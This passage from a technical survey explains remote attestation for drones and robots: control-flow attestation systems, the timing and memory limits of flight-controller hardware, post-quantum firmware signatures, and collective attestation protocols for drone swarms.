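1. A asks B for its GPS coordinates, with a nonce and a flag that requests attestation.
2. A monitor built into B's uORB identifies every module that contributes to the coordinates. It discards stored messages, because modules may have produced them before monitoring began, and the modules generate new ones.
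3. A second monitor records how often each of these modules makes each jump whose destination the program determines as it runs.
4. B signs the coordinates together with these counts and sends them to A.
5. A verifies the signature, checks that every jump is in the module's control-flow graph, and applies any rules about loop counts.

A list of items with counts is called a *multiset*. DIAT uses a special hash that gives the same result whatever order the items arrive in, so B can update it after each jump and needs to keep only the hash in secure memory. In the test, the GPS module made 22,249 recorded jumps, of which only 173 were different. Sending the full list would take about 178 KB, compared with 2.8 KB for the counts. A also doesn't need a list of permitted paths, because it can check each jump separately. But this method also loses the order of events inside a loop.

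On a Pixhawk flight controller with a 168 MHz Cortex-M4 processor, DIAT took 835 milliseconds to produce the evidence for GPS coordinates and 849 milliseconds to check it. Almost all of that time was spent on the special hash, which takes 37 microseconds per update, or about 823 milliseconds for 22,249 jumps. Attesting all 13 running modules would have taken nearly 40 seconds.

The savings vary widely with the type of data:

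| Data requested | Modules to attest | Share of all recorded jumps |
|---|---|---|
| GPS coordinates | 1 of 13 | 2% |
| Gyroscope | 2 of 8 | 20% |
| Accelerometer | 2 of 7 | 25% |
| Battery status | 12 of 13 | 98% |
| Command state | 12 of 12 | 100% |

Abera and colleagues wanted attestation not to delay sending or using data, and they demonstrated several drones flying in formation. Attestation is still slow for avoiding collisions. If drone A waits for the check to finish, drone B's position is about 1.7 seconds old, and at 10 metres per second B has moved 17 metres. A could act on the position immediately and check it afterwards, but then it would sometimes act on false data. Faster hashing hardware would reduce the delay.

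DIAT also needs hardware that isolates the modules from each other and from the operating system. Otherwise, an attacker who controls one module could alter another's memory or the monitors. The Pixhawk's processor lacked this hardware, so the test shows the overhead of recording and checking jumps, but not that of a complete, protected system.

### ARI: a record of the whole flight

A delivery drone may fly for a long time without receiving a command, and an attack may take effect long after the message that caused it. *ARI* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) therefore attests an entire mission. It also records when parts of the program run, because a correct motor command can destabilize a drone if it comes at the wrong moment.

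The amount of data is the main obstacle. ArduCopter, the ArduPilot firmware for multicopters, makes more than 3.1 million jumps per second. Recording all of them with an existing method added 522 per cent overhead, enough to stop the drone from flying.

To record less, ARI divides the program into *compartments*. The developer writes a policy that marks some as critical, such as the attitude controller, which keeps the drone level. ARI records the detailed path inside critical compartments. Elsewhere it records only each move from one compartment to another and the time it happened.

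An attacker could still break into an unrecorded compartment, so ARI has to stop that compartment's code from interfering with the critical ones. The compiler inserts instructions that confine each compartment's jumps and memory access, a technique called *software fault isolation*. This isolation also protects the log, so the program can store events in ordinary memory without switching to the secure world each time. A separate task later sends the events in batches for signing.

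Within a critical compartment, the log records one bit for the outcome of each conditional branch and the destination of each indirect jump. A running hash covers all the return addresses. The verifier uses the log to replay the program, checks the jumps against the control-flow graph and recalculates the hash. It also compares the recorded times and important variables with the values expected for the mission.

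One test of ARI simulated GPS jamming that blocked three out of every four position messages. Whenever a message was missing, a minor task finished early, which made the navigation task start at irregular times. This can destabilize a drone even though every jump the program makes is permitted. ARI's timestamps revealed the irregularity because the policy had marked navigation as critical. The overhead was 7.4 per cent.

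Across four policies, ARI increased ArduCopter's running time by 6.7 to 17.2 per cent. On a real quadcopter, 22 tasks took 4 to 30 per cent longer. Each task's average running time stayed within its limit, but an occasional run could still have been late. The ArduCopter tests used the kind of processor found in a Raspberry Pi, which is much more powerful than a typical flight controller. On microcontrollers, the researchers tested only a syringe pump and an oxygen concentrator, with overhead of up to 15.8 per cent.

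ARI's log for an hour of flight was 0.03 to 0.65 GB, depending on the policy, compared with 1.16 GB for a record of every jump. Checking the control flow took up to 10.4 minutes. If the log is collected after landing, the results can help the operator decide whether the drone may fly again, but they come too late to stop an attack in the air.

The evidence also depends on a good policy. In a trial with 21 developers, 93.7 per cent of the first policies detected the intended attack. Most of those that failed came from developers with no experience of robotic vehicles.

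### Earlier verdicts and cheaper recording

*ARTO* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) addresses the delay by splitting the work between the vehicle and a remote verifier. The vehicle checks short segments of the program's execution path as the program runs and caches the results. The remote verifier examines the path in its full context. ARTO also protects important variables by checking both their values and the places in memory from which the program reads them. In tests on robotic vehicle autopilots, it countered control-flow hijacking and attacks on data while staying within real-time limits.

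A vehicle's next action determines how soon it needs an attestation verdict. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026) requires evidence to be valid, recent and complete before a physical deadline that changes with the vehicle's situation. The study tested TPM and file measurements rather than control flow. It found that the interval between attestations matters about as much as decision time, and an operator can change that interval without new hardware.

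Some processor features can reduce the overhead of recording what a program does. *RunPBA* (2025) uses PACBTI, a feature of some recent Arm microcontrollers that authenticates return addresses and restricts where indirect jumps may land. PACBTI is built into the processor, whereas many earlier designs needed custom circuits. The Cortex-M4 and M7 processors common in flight controllers don't have it, so most existing drones would need a new board.

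The recording code needs protection of its own, especially when it runs inside the application it monitors. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) requires that an attacker who controls the rest of the application can reach the recording code only through its approved functions, and cannot alter its records or forge its evidence.

### WarpGuard: attesting the graphics processor

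The systems described so far record only the main processor, but a robot's neural networks usually run on its graphics processor (GPU). The GPU runs programs called *kernels*, and earlier research showed that attackers could overwrite return addresses there too. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at NVIDIA, presents a system that covers both processors of a Jetson Orin Nano.

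A GPU may run thousands of threads at once, too many to record separately. NVIDIA's GPUs run them in groups of 32, called *warps*, whose threads normally execute the same instruction together. WarpGuard therefore makes one record for each warp. If the threads in a warp take different branches, it records each subgroup.

WarpGuard also records which kernel the main program starts, from which point in its code, and with how many threads, because an attacker could swap one genuine kernel for another. In the paper's example, the attacker replaces an obstacle detector with a genuine model that is meant for another task and usually reports no obstacle. Each kernel would still follow a permitted path, but the verifier could use its policy to detect that the wrong one had started.

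In the team's security test, WarpGuard detected a return-address attack on the GPU. The researchers argued, but did not test, that it would also detect altered or swapped kernels and changed launch settings. The prototype collects the main processor's execution path but doesn't check it, and a person has to compare the kernel launches with the policy. It identifies kernels with FNV-1a, a fast hash not designed to resist deliberate forgery, so a production version would need a stronger one. It keeps its GPU records in memory that a compromised kernel can write to, so an attacker might erase evidence before the main processor collects it.

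Recording every basic block made eight neural networks between 15.5 and 120 times slower. YOLOv3-Tiny, an object detector, processed only 0.22 images per second, too slow for avoiding obstacles. Recording only the start of each function reduced the slowdown to between 1.9 and 6.9 times. The image classifier ResNet-50 could then process 82 images per second, fast enough for many robots, but this setting can miss a diversion that stays inside one function. Lindenmeier and colleagues attribute most of the overhead to the general-purpose tools they used to insert the recording code. Tracing hardware can keep the overhead below 5 per cent on a main processor, but they know of no publicly available equivalent for NVIDIA's GPUs.

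### Correct execution with a bad result

Even a complete and accurate record of execution shows only what the software did with its input. If an attacker transmits a false GPS signal, the drone's GPS module processes it as it would a real one, following permitted paths and setting every variable as programmed. DIAT would attach valid evidence to the false coordinates, and neighbouring drones would accept them. Its designers assume trustworthy sensors and explicitly exclude GPS spoofing, although GPS coordinates are their main example.

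Neural networks have a similar problem. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues, 2025) describes small, deliberate changes to sensor input that can make a drone's neural network detect obstacles that don't exist. A typical image network performs the same sequence of calculations whether or not it recognizes a person in the picture, so the execution path reveals almost nothing about whether the answer is right. The same applies if an attacker changes the network's weights in memory, because the kernels still run correctly. WarpGuard's threat model excludes attacks that alter only data on the GPU.

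A program can also do harm while running as its developer wrote it. In UniPwn's command injection, the attacker's text probably followed the same path through the set-up program as a real network name would, so control-flow attestation of that program might not have detected the attack. It would have been more likely to detect an attack using the memory error in UniBLEed, if that attack diverted the program from its permitted paths.

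Detecting false sensor input requires information beyond the program's execution path. A drone can compare its GPS position with the motion its accelerometers report, or check whether its movements are physically possible. Wang and colleagues note that ARI's records of important variables and timing could help reveal such inconsistencies but couldn't confirm that someone had attacked a sensor. A faulty receiver or an unusual gust of wind might produce the same readings.

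## Time, memory and energy limits of embedded hardware

Verifying software takes processor time and memory, and usually requires secure storage for a key. A robot's onboard computer has enough of all three, but the microcontrollers that drive its motors have much less and can least tolerate a pause.

### Three classes of hardware

A single drone can contain all three classes of hardware in this table. Small microcontrollers manage individual motors, batteries and sensors. The flight controller in the table is a Pixhawk 6X, which uses the STM32H753 chip, and the onboard computer is a Jetson Orin.

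| | Small microcontroller | Flight controller | Onboard computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | A few KB to a few hundred KB | 2 MB of flash, 1 MB of working memory | 4 to 64 GB of working memory, plus a disk |
| Isolation | None on the simplest chips | Memory protection unit, if the firmware uses it | Separate memory for each program, and TrustZone |
| Key storage | Ordinary flash memory | Flash memory behind read-out protection | Fuses and OP-TEE |
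| Cryptographic hardware | Usually none | Hash and encryption units on some chips | Dedicated security controller |

According to *ASAP* (2022), the simplest chips, such as the ATmega and MSP430, usually run software directly on the hardware, with no privilege levels to separate trusted code from the rest. A single memory error can therefore expose everything on the chip, including its keys. SMART and VRASED protect one key with an added circuit, but a manufacturer can't add that circuit to a chip it has already bought.

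A flight controller's memory protection unit can keep one task out of another's memory, but the firmware has to turn it on. PX4 runs on NuttX, a small real-time operating system. *SMARM+* (Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon, 2026) points out that NuttX doesn't isolate tasks from each other by default. A memory error in a minor module could then let an attacker change the control loop or read a MAVLink key. The STM32H753's Cortex-M7 core also lacks TrustZone. Some newer microcontrollers, including those with a Cortex-M33 core, have it but usually run at lower speeds.

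### Why measurement conflicts with control

SMART turns off interrupts while it examines memory because malware could otherwise relocate during the check and avoid detection. For example, if an attestation program hashes memory from the lowest address to the highest, malware in the upper half could interrupt it halfway through, copy itself into the lower half, which has already been hashed, and restore the original contents of the upper half. The final hash would then match the reference value.

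Without interrupts, however, the control loop can't run either. STMicroelectronics' *Cryptographic performance on STM32H7 series V4.x* gives a speed of 15.1 MB per second for SHA-256 in software on the STM32H753 at 400 MHz. Hashing all 2 MB of flash memory would take

2 MB ÷ 15.1 MB/s = 0.132 s

A loop that runs 400 times a second has 2.5 milliseconds per cycle, so the drone would miss 53 cycles. Its motors would meanwhile stay at their last commanded speeds. A drone turning at 200 degrees per second would rotate another 26 degrees before the controller could respond.

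The chip's built-in hash unit is much faster. Oryx Embedded's *Crypto Benchmark on STM32H7 MCU* lists it at 105 MB per second, which shortens the pause to 19 milliseconds, or about 8 cycles. The closely related STM32H743, also common in flight controllers, lacks the unit. Older chips hash more slowly in software. At the 5.8 MB per second listed in Oryx Embedded's *Crypto Benchmark on STM32F7 MCU*, the same job would take about 350 milliseconds, or 138 cycles.

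### Measuring without stopping the control loop

The simplest solution is to measure memory only on the ground, where a pause of a fraction of a second does no harm. But malware that arrives after take-off and erases itself before landing will escape the measurements made before and after the flight. This is an example of what *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (2020) calls the gap between "time of check" and "time of use".

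With *scheduled self-measurement*, the robot starts each measurement itself when it has no urgent work, and stores the result until a verifier collects it. This suits machines that are often out of radio range. The robot needs a timer and storage that malware can't alter, and it will still miss malware that is absent during a measurement. If a robot measures itself at a random moment in every ten-minute period, it has roughly a 10 per cent chance of catching malware that stays for one minute. A parked ground robot can easily spare 132 milliseconds for a measurement, but a hovering drone is never idle for that long.

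*Locked memory* keeps malware from moving by blocking all writes to the memory being examined. A flight controller can lock its firmware, which doesn't change in flight. It can't lock its working memory, because the control loop constantly writes to it, so malware that exists only there remains undetected. Updates and changes to any settings stored in the locked area also have to wait until it is unlocked.

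#### Shuffled blocks

The SMARM scheme divides memory into blocks and measures them in a secret random order. It turns off interrupts only while hashing each block, so the control loop can run between blocks. Malware can also run then, but the secret order hides which blocks SMARM has already measured.

Suppose there are n blocks and the malware fits into one of them. Its best strategy is to move to another block after each measurement. Each time, it has a 1/n chance of being in the block that SMARM measures next, so its chance of surviving the whole round is

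(1 − 1/n)ⁿ ≈ 0.37

for large n. Seven rounds reduce this to 0.37⁷, or less than 0.1 per cent.

Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon tested SMARM on a 110 MHz Cortex-M33 with TrustZone, which protected the key and the secret order in which memory blocks were measured. With 1,024-byte blocks, one round over 512 KB took 490 milliseconds but blocked interrupts for less than 1 millisecond at a time, and a test task running alongside it kept its normal rate. Under the FreeRTOS operating system, tasks meant to run 100 or 1,000 times a second slowed to about 55 per cent of their normal rate with 2,048-byte blocks and to 27 per cent with 4,096-byte blocks.

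Lost clock ticks would explain these figures. Hashing a 4,096-byte block takes about 3.8 milliseconds. If a timer interrupt marks every millisecond, the operating system counts only one tick in that time, and its clock runs at about 27 per cent of the correct speed. A flight controller that relied on this clock would miscalculate how far the drone had turned between two gyroscope readings. *Resolving Conflicts Between RTOS Timekeeping and Uninterruptable Trusted Computing* (2026) addresses the problem of lost ticks.

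Smaller blocks need more protected memory to store the order in which they are measured, from 576 bytes for 1,024-byte blocks to 13 KB for 64-byte blocks. Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon offer two ways to reduce this memory use. With 1,024-byte blocks, keeping only a list of the blocks already measured takes 64 bytes and 7 per cent more time, while calculating each position from a key takes 16 bytes and 48 per cent more time.

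At STMicroelectronics' measured speed, hashing a 1,024-byte block on the STM32H753 would take 68 microseconds, or 2.7 per cent of a 400 Hz cycle. Hashing one block per cycle would cover the 2 MB of flash in about 4.9 seconds, and seven rounds would take 34 seconds. The control software would need at least 68 microseconds to spare even in its slowest cycle. This calculation covers only timing, because the Cortex-M7 has no secure world in which to hide the order of the blocks.

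Attestation uses negligible energy for a drone, but the amount can matter for a small sensor. One SMARM round used 145 millijoules, including what the rest of the development board drew. Seven rounds would use about 1 joule, as much as a 200-watt drone uses in 5 milliseconds of hovering. A sensor that ran one round every minute would use about 209 joules a day and empty a 10,000-joule battery in seven weeks.

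### RT-TEE: guaranteeing processor time

A trusted execution environment prevents other software from reading or changing its code and keys, but it doesn't guarantee that its own programs will run. Usually, the secure world runs only when the main operating system calls it. *Privaros* (2020), a privacy framework for delivery drones, uses TrustZone in the standard way, with the private key and attestation in the secure world and all the drone's applications in the normal world.

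An intruder who controls the normal world can stop calling the secure world. This is tolerable for attestation, because a verifier that receives no answer can treat the drone as compromised. But if a developer moved the control loop into the secure world to protect it, the intruder could crash the drone without changing the protected code.

RT-TEE, which researchers at Washington University in St. Louis published in 2022, tries to guarantee that protected control tasks run on time. It has three main parts:

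1. A hardware timer under the secure world's control interrupts the normal world. An intruder there cannot turn this timer off, so the secure world always regains the processor.
2. A scheduler divides processor time between the two worlds and then among the tasks in each. It reserves enough time for the control task to meet its deadlines.
3. A monitor controls access to sensors and motors, because a control task also fails if an intruder switches off its gyroscope. Device drivers are large and often contain flaws, so RT-TEE removes the functions that the control task doesn't need and confines the rest in a software sandbox.

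The prototypes were built for Linux-class Arm processors and for microcontrollers with TrustZone. The tests used a simulated rover, plane and quadcopter, as well as a real quadcopter, which was the only vehicle tested with physical motors and sensors.

RT-TEE also puts more code into the secure world. A flaw in the control software or a driver there could endanger the keys, so the design trims and confines the drivers. A Cortex-M7 flight controller lacks TrustZone, so it can't use RT-TEE.

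### The size of post-quantum signatures

*Post-quantum* signatures rely on mathematical problems that should be hard to solve even for the large quantum computers that could break ed25519 and RSA. The US standards institute NIST has approved several, including ML-DSA, which is based on high-dimensional grids called lattices, and LMS, whose security depends only on a hash function.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) maintains a list of approved algorithms called CNSA 2.0. According to Stern (2026), the list specifies ML-DSA-87, the largest version of ML-DSA, for general use. For firmware, it allows LMS or the similar XMSS and recommends LMS with 192-bit hashes.

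| Scheme | Public key | Signature | Verification at 400 MHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| ed25519 | 32 bytes | 64 bytes | 5 to 12 ms, measured |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes | About 10 to 13 ms, estimated |
| LMS, 192-bit hashes, 32,768 signatures | 48 bytes | 1,020 bytes | About 30 ms, estimated |

STMicroelectronics and Oryx Embedded measured the Ed25519 times on the STM32H753, using short messages. The ML-DSA estimate assumes 4 to 5 million clock cycles, roughly what optimized code needs on the slower Cortex-M4.

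The LMS estimate follows from how the scheme works. The signer hashes the firmware to 24 bytes and has a chain of 255 successive hashes for each byte. The byte's value determines which point on the chain the signer reveals, and the verifier hashes from there to the end. Two more chains encode a checksum, which stops an attacker from hashing further along the chains to forge a signature for a different message. The verifier then combines the ends of all 26 chains and follows a hash tree, like the one in dm-verity, up to the public key.

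Verifying the signature takes about 3,400 short hashes on average. STMicroelectronics measured about 9 microseconds per hash, so a verification should take roughly 30 milliseconds. The 26 chain values take up 624 bytes of the signature, the path through the tree takes up 360, and the remaining 36 hold a random value and labels.

#### One signature at start-up

A larger signature makes little difference at start-up. An ML-DSA-87 signature adds about 0.2 per cent to a 2 MB firmware image, and the drone isn't flying while it checks the signature. Hashing the image takes far longer. Ed25519 uses SHA-512, which Oryx Embedded measured at 4.5 MB per second on this chip, so hashing 2 MB takes about 450 milliseconds.

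#### A signature on every message

ML-DSA-87 signatures would be impractical for frequent messages on a slow radio link. A telemetry radio that carries 5,760 bytes per second would need 11 milliseconds to send an ed25519 signature, 177 milliseconds for an LMS signature and 803 milliseconds for an ML-DSA-87 signature. At 50 messages a second, the ML-DSA-87 signatures alone would need 40 times the link's capacity.

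Verifying 50 ed25519 signatures a second would take at least a quarter of the processor's time, and verifying the same number of ML-DSA-87 signatures would take half or more. Each LMS key can sign only a fixed number of messages. At this rate, a key with 32,768 signatures would run out in 11 minutes, and reusing one of its one-time keys could let an attacker forge a signature. The limit hardly matters for firmware, because few manufacturers will ever publish that many releases, but the signing computer must keep a reliable record of the one-time keys it has used.

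Devices that communicate by radio usually use large signatures only when they connect and agree on a shared secret key. They then protect each message with a short authentication code (see the section on authenticating commands).

### Boot ROMs that cannot change

A manufacturer can add post-quantum signatures to UEFI, the Linux kernel and model files through an update, but it can't update a boot ROM like the Orin's, which accepts only RSA and elliptic-curve keys. An attacker who learned to forge the signatures the ROM accepts could replace an early boot stage with one that skips all the later checks. Attaching a second, post-quantum signature to that stage wouldn't help, because the ROM can't verify it.

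The attacker would still need a way to write the forged software to the robot, such as physical access, root access or control of the update server, but secure boot is meant to cover those cases.

PX4 and ArduPilot drones are easier to convert because the manufacturer can replace the bootloader in their rewritable flash memory with one that checks new signatures. The manufacturer should install it while the old signatures are still secure, because the drone uses them to authenticate the update. If the manufacturer has permanently write-protected the bootloader, it must replace the chip or the board.

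The new code and keys also have to fit in memory. Ten ML-DSA-87 public keys, enough to fill ArduPilot's key slots, would take about 26 KB, compared with 320 bytes for ed25519 and 480 bytes for LMS. PX4's bootloader and its keys have to share a 128 KB sector. STMicroelectronics' *X-CUBE-PQC* already provides ML-DSA, LMS and XMSS code, but for the STM32H563, a Cortex-M33 chip, not for the STM32H753.

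### The warnings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies found them while testing unreleased AI models. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

The statement recommends moving to post-quantum standards because they rely on different mathematics, which suggests that the weaknesses are in today's public-key systems. It doesn't name the affected algorithms or mention embedded devices, so an owner can't tell whether a robot's RSA or ed25519 signatures are included. The two companies plan to convert their own systems by mid-2027, but a manufacturer can't match that schedule for robots whose boot ROMs accept only older signatures.

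In a release of 2 December, reprinted in Design & Reuse's *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography to Protect National Security Systems*, the NSA warns that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be impossible to update after purchase. It tells operators of US national security systems to list the cryptography in their equipment, including the checks on firmware, and to plan to replace hardware where necessary. It also says new equipment should have enough memory and processing power for future algorithms. Stern (2025) had already advised that new hardware would probably need a quantum-resistant signature at its root of trust.

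*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. This would cover many military drones. An executive order has also moved the deadline for converting US federal systems from 2035 to 2030. Neither rule directly binds private delivery companies or owners of robot vacuum cleaners.

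An attacker can record encrypted video from a robot today and decrypt it years later, so the data may already be at risk. A forged firmware signature is useful only while robots still accept that type of signature, so the risk of forgery is greatest for robots with a fixed boot ROM and a long working life.

Manufacturers choosing a replacement also have to consider separate results from Anthropic on the lattices behind ML-DSA. Anthropic found a quantum algorithm whose running time grows much more slowly than that of earlier attacks as the lattices get larger in a certain way. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, concludes that the algorithm doesn't threaten ML-DSA in practice, because even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version. The group still expects the attack to improve,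 and recommends using the highest security level possible, combining schemes based on different mathematics, and making each scheme replaceable.

A boot ROM can't follow the last recommendation, which strengthens the case for using LMS there, because LMS depends only on a hash function. The manufacturer could also design the ROM to require both an LMS and an ed25519 signature, so that an attacker would have to break both schemes to forge the boot software. On a chip like the STM32H753, this would add about 1 KB and 30 milliseconds compared with checking ed25519 alone.

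## Attesting a whole swarm

Attesting a single drone on the ground takes a fraction of a second. In a *swarm*, a group of machines that work together and often relay each other's messages, the verifier has to repeat the exchange with every member. Messages to a distant member also take up radio time at each drone that relays them.

The table counts one request and one answer per device, and counts each relay as a separate message. It assumes that hashing takes 132 milliseconds, as on the flight controller in the previous section, and that a message takes 20 milliseconds to cross one link. It leaves out cryptography and radio congestion.

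| Method | 10 devices | 1,000 devices |
|---|---|---|
| One by one, all within the verifier's range | 20 messages, 1.7 s | 2,000 messages, 2.9 min |
| One by one, through a tree with four children per device | 48 messages, 2.3 s | 11,094 messages, 5.9 min |
| One by one, along a chain | 110 messages, 3.5 s | 1,001,000 messages, 5.6 hours |
| Answers combined in the same tree | 20 messages, 0.25 s | 2,000 messages, 0.37 s |

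If a verifier sends all its challenges at once, the devices can hash at the same time, but they still have to relay just as many messages. In *collective attestation*, devices combine their answers on the way back, so each link carries only one request and one reply.

### SEDA: each device checks its children

*SEDA* (Asokan, Brasser and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first main protocol of this kind. Before deployment, the operator gives each device a signing key and a certificate that contains the expected hash of its software. When a device joins the swarm, it exchanges certificates with its neighbours, which gives it the hash to expect from each one, and agrees on a secret key with each.

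An attestation runs as follows:

1. The verifier sends a nonce to any one device, the initiator.
2. The initiator creates a session number and sends it to its neighbours, which pass it on. Each device accepts the first sender as its parent and turns away later requests with the same session number. The links between parents and children form a *spanning tree*, which connects all the devices without any loops.
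3. Each device hashes its software and sends its parent an authentication code computed over the hash, the session number and a nonce from the parent.
4. The parent computes the same code from the reference value. If the two codes match, the child passes.
5. The parent also adds up how many devices below it passed (β) and how many took part (τ), and sends both totals to its own parent with a second authentication code.
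6. The initiator signs the final totals, the verifier's nonce and its own hash. In a swarm of s devices, the verifier accepts the result only if the signature and the initiator's hash are valid and β = τ = s − 1, because the initiator doesn't count itself.

If bₗ is 1 when child l passes and 0 when it fails, the parent calculates

β = Σ(bₗ + βₗ) and τ = Σ(1 + τₗ)

Suppose a parent has two children. One is healthy and has four healthy devices below it, and the other is infected and has no devices below it. The parent reports β = 5 and τ = 6.

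The result gives the verifier only the number of devices that passed, without identifying those that failed. An extension adds the identities of the failed devices, which makes the messages longer. In the basic version, a device with five neighbours sends at most 348 bytes, receives at most 396 and stores 268.

Asokan and colleagues simulated swarms of up to a million devices. In tree-shaped networks, the running time grew logarithmically with the number of devices. Their charts show running times under 25 seconds for 8 MHz chips and under 1.6 seconds for 24 MHz chips. The 25-second figure apparently leaves out the initiator's signature, which they estimate takes 56.9 seconds on the slower chip.

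The shape of the network matters more than its size. Again without the signature, the paper's formula gives about 3 seconds for 1,000 of the slower devices in a tree with four children per device, and about seven and a half minutes in a chain.

For very large swarms, the paper suggests checking a random sample, which would be about 9 per cent of the devices in a swarm of 100,000. A sample of that size can estimate the share of infected devices, but it would miss a single infected device 91 per cent of the time. *slimIoT* (2018) describes a later protocol, WISE, that also reduces the number of messages by attesting only some of the devices.

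SEDA assumes that every device is reachable and that the links between devices stay the same during the run, although the swarm may move as a whole. It also assumes that attackers use only software and can't reach the protected attestation code or keys. Asokan and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption about attackers is unrealistic for military and police drones. An attacker who extracts one device's keys can forge results for that device and every device below it in the tree. If the initiator has four children, capturing one of them could compromise the results for about a quarter of the swarm.

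### SANA: untrusted relays

Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues, in *SANA*, removed the need to trust the devices that combine the answers. In their 2016 protocol, each attested device signs its own report, and the relays only multiply the signatures together. In simplified form, device i has a private key xᵢ and a public key Pᵢ = g^xᵢ. If its software is acceptable, it signs a standard message M, which contains the nonce and a hash of the list of acceptable software:

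- each signature: σᵢ = H(M)^xᵢ
- combined signature: σ = σ₁ × σ₂ × … × σₙ
- combined public key: P = P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ

The verifier tests whether e(σ, g) = e(H(M), P), where e is a *pairing*, a function on elliptic-curve points for which e(uᵃ, vᵇ) = e(u, v)ᵃᵇ. If every device signed M, both sides equal e(H(M), g) raised to the sum of the private keys, so one test can cover a million devices.

A device running any other software signs the hash of that software instead, and the relays forward that hash and the device's public key with the combined signature. This shows the verifier which devices failed and what software they were running. The report takes 32 bytes if every device is healthy. Each failed device adds 32 bytes, and each different bad hash adds 20 bytes.

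Signing takes 2.2 seconds on a small embedded device, which is a long time for a processor that also has to fly a drone. Devices answer only requests that carry a token from the owner, with an expiry time and a counter, so that an outsider can't repeatedly trigger this work across the swarm. In simulation, SANA attested a million devices in 2.5 seconds. The relays in that test apparently included Raspberry Pis and cloud servers, because small devices would need several seconds just to combine the signatures.

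An attacker who captures a device can lie about that device but not about any other. A dishonest relay can't forge a healthy result, but it can discard signatures. The published protocol requires a signature from every device, so the test fails if even one is missing. The verifier can remove a missing device's key from P only if it can identify that device.

### DARPA: missed heartbeats as a sign of capture

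SANA limits the damage from a captured device but doesn't reveal the capture. *DARPA*, a 2016 protocol by Ibrahim, Sadeghi and colleagues, is designed to detect it, relying on the fact that an attacker usually has to switch a device off to extract its keys. At regular intervals, every device broadcasts a *heartbeat*, an authenticated message with its identity and the time, which the other devices record and pass on.

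The interval between heartbeats has to be shorter than the time an attacker needs. A device can be absent without missing a heartbeat for at most

t_heartbeat + 2δ + t_transmission

where δ is the largest difference between two devices' clocks. With a heartbeat every 60 seconds, clocks that agree to within 1 second and up to 13 seconds for a message to cross the swarm, this is 75 seconds.

In one version of the protocol, each device sends the verifier a signed log of which devices were absent and when. In a lighter version, each device keeps a single flag, which changes from 1 to 0 if any other device misses a heartbeat. During attestation, each device computes an authentication code over its flag and the nonce, and the swarm combines the codes with XOR. The verifier computes the result expected if every flag were still 1. A mismatch means that at least one device was absent, but it doesn't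 identify which. Even an attacker who captures all the devices except one can't reset the flag on the remaining device.

Ibrahim and colleagues combine the heartbeats with SEDA, which checks the software. They found that malware could defeat the combination by turning back the devices' clocks, which made the devices accept late heartbeats. Each device therefore needs a clock that software can't change.

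Every device forwards every heartbeat, so a round takes about 400 messages for 20 drones and a million for 1,000. In a simulation of 1,000 devices, a round took about 13 seconds. *Scalable Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks for Embedded Devices in Mesh Networks* (Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer, 2017) presents a protocol in which the number of messages grows only in proportion to the size of the swarm. A leader creates a new secret for each period, and devices pass it only to neighbours that know the previous one, so a device that is absent for a whole period can't rejoin. The verifier can identify the compromised devices if they make up less than half of the swarm.

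Both protocols assume that capture takes a long time, and Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer cite hours to weeks in a specialized laboratory. Many drones would be much easier to attack. If the manufacturer hasn't locked a flight controller's chip, someone with a debug probe could probably copy its keys within minutes. Drones also go offline for ordinary reasons, such as a battery change, which can take longer than the 75 seconds in the example.

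### PADS: a shared status list without a tree

As drones cross paths, the neighbours each one can reach keep changing. *Remote Attestation* (2021), a literature review, explains that trees cope poorly with faults and take a lot of work to rebuild when the network changes. *ERASMUS* (2017) points out that SEDA and SANA both need the network to stay almost unchanged throughout the attestation.

Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues (2018), in *PADS*, do without a tree. Every device checks itself at the same moment, which a secret random sequence determines in advance, and compares its hash with a stored list of acceptable ones. It then keeps a status list with two bits for every device in the swarm:

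- 10 means healthy.
- 00 means compromised.
- 11 means unknown.

At first, each device's list records only its own status. The device broadcasts its list at regular intervals and combines each list it receives with its own, using a bitwise AND. In a swarm of four, a healthy drone 1 starts with 10 11 11 11 and a compromised drone 2 starts with 11 00 11 11. After they exchange lists, both have 10 00 11 11. Protected code handles the lists, so malware on drone 2 can't change its entry to healthy.

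The verifier can get the list, which gives the status of each drone, from any healthy device within range. A message takes 2n + 224 bits for n devices, or 33 bytes for 20 drones. In a simulation of 8,196 devices moving at random, 95 per cent of them had results for 95 per cent of the reachable devices in under 70 seconds.

At that size, each message takes about 2 KB, and the devices sent one every half second. The smallest simulated swarm had 128 devices in a square kilometre with a radio range of 75 metres, so each had only about two neighbours on average. In a denser swarm, eight devices within range of each other would together need more than the radio channel's 250 kilobits per second.

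In the version that Ambrosin and colleagues tested, all the devices share one key. An attacker who extracted it from a captured drone could forge the status of the whole swarm, the same weakness that made UniPwn so serious. The paper also allows separate key pairs, but a small device can take a thousand times as long to compute a signature as an authentication code.

### Twenty drones and a lost link

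Suppose 20 drones are inspecting a valley when a hill blocks the only radio link between drones 1 to 10 and drones 11 to 20. The verifier can reach only the first group, which includes drone 1, the initiator. Drones 7 and 15 are running altered software, and both still answer requests.

| Protocol | What the verifier receives | What it can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| SEDA | β = 8 and τ = 9, where both should be 19 | One drone failed and ten are missing |
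| SANA | A combined signature from ten drones | Nothing until it removes the ten missing drones' keys, and then that drone 7 failed |
| DARPA, with flags | A combined code with the wrong value | At least one drone was absent |
| PADS | 9 healthy, 1 compromised, 10 unknown | The status of each drone in the first group |

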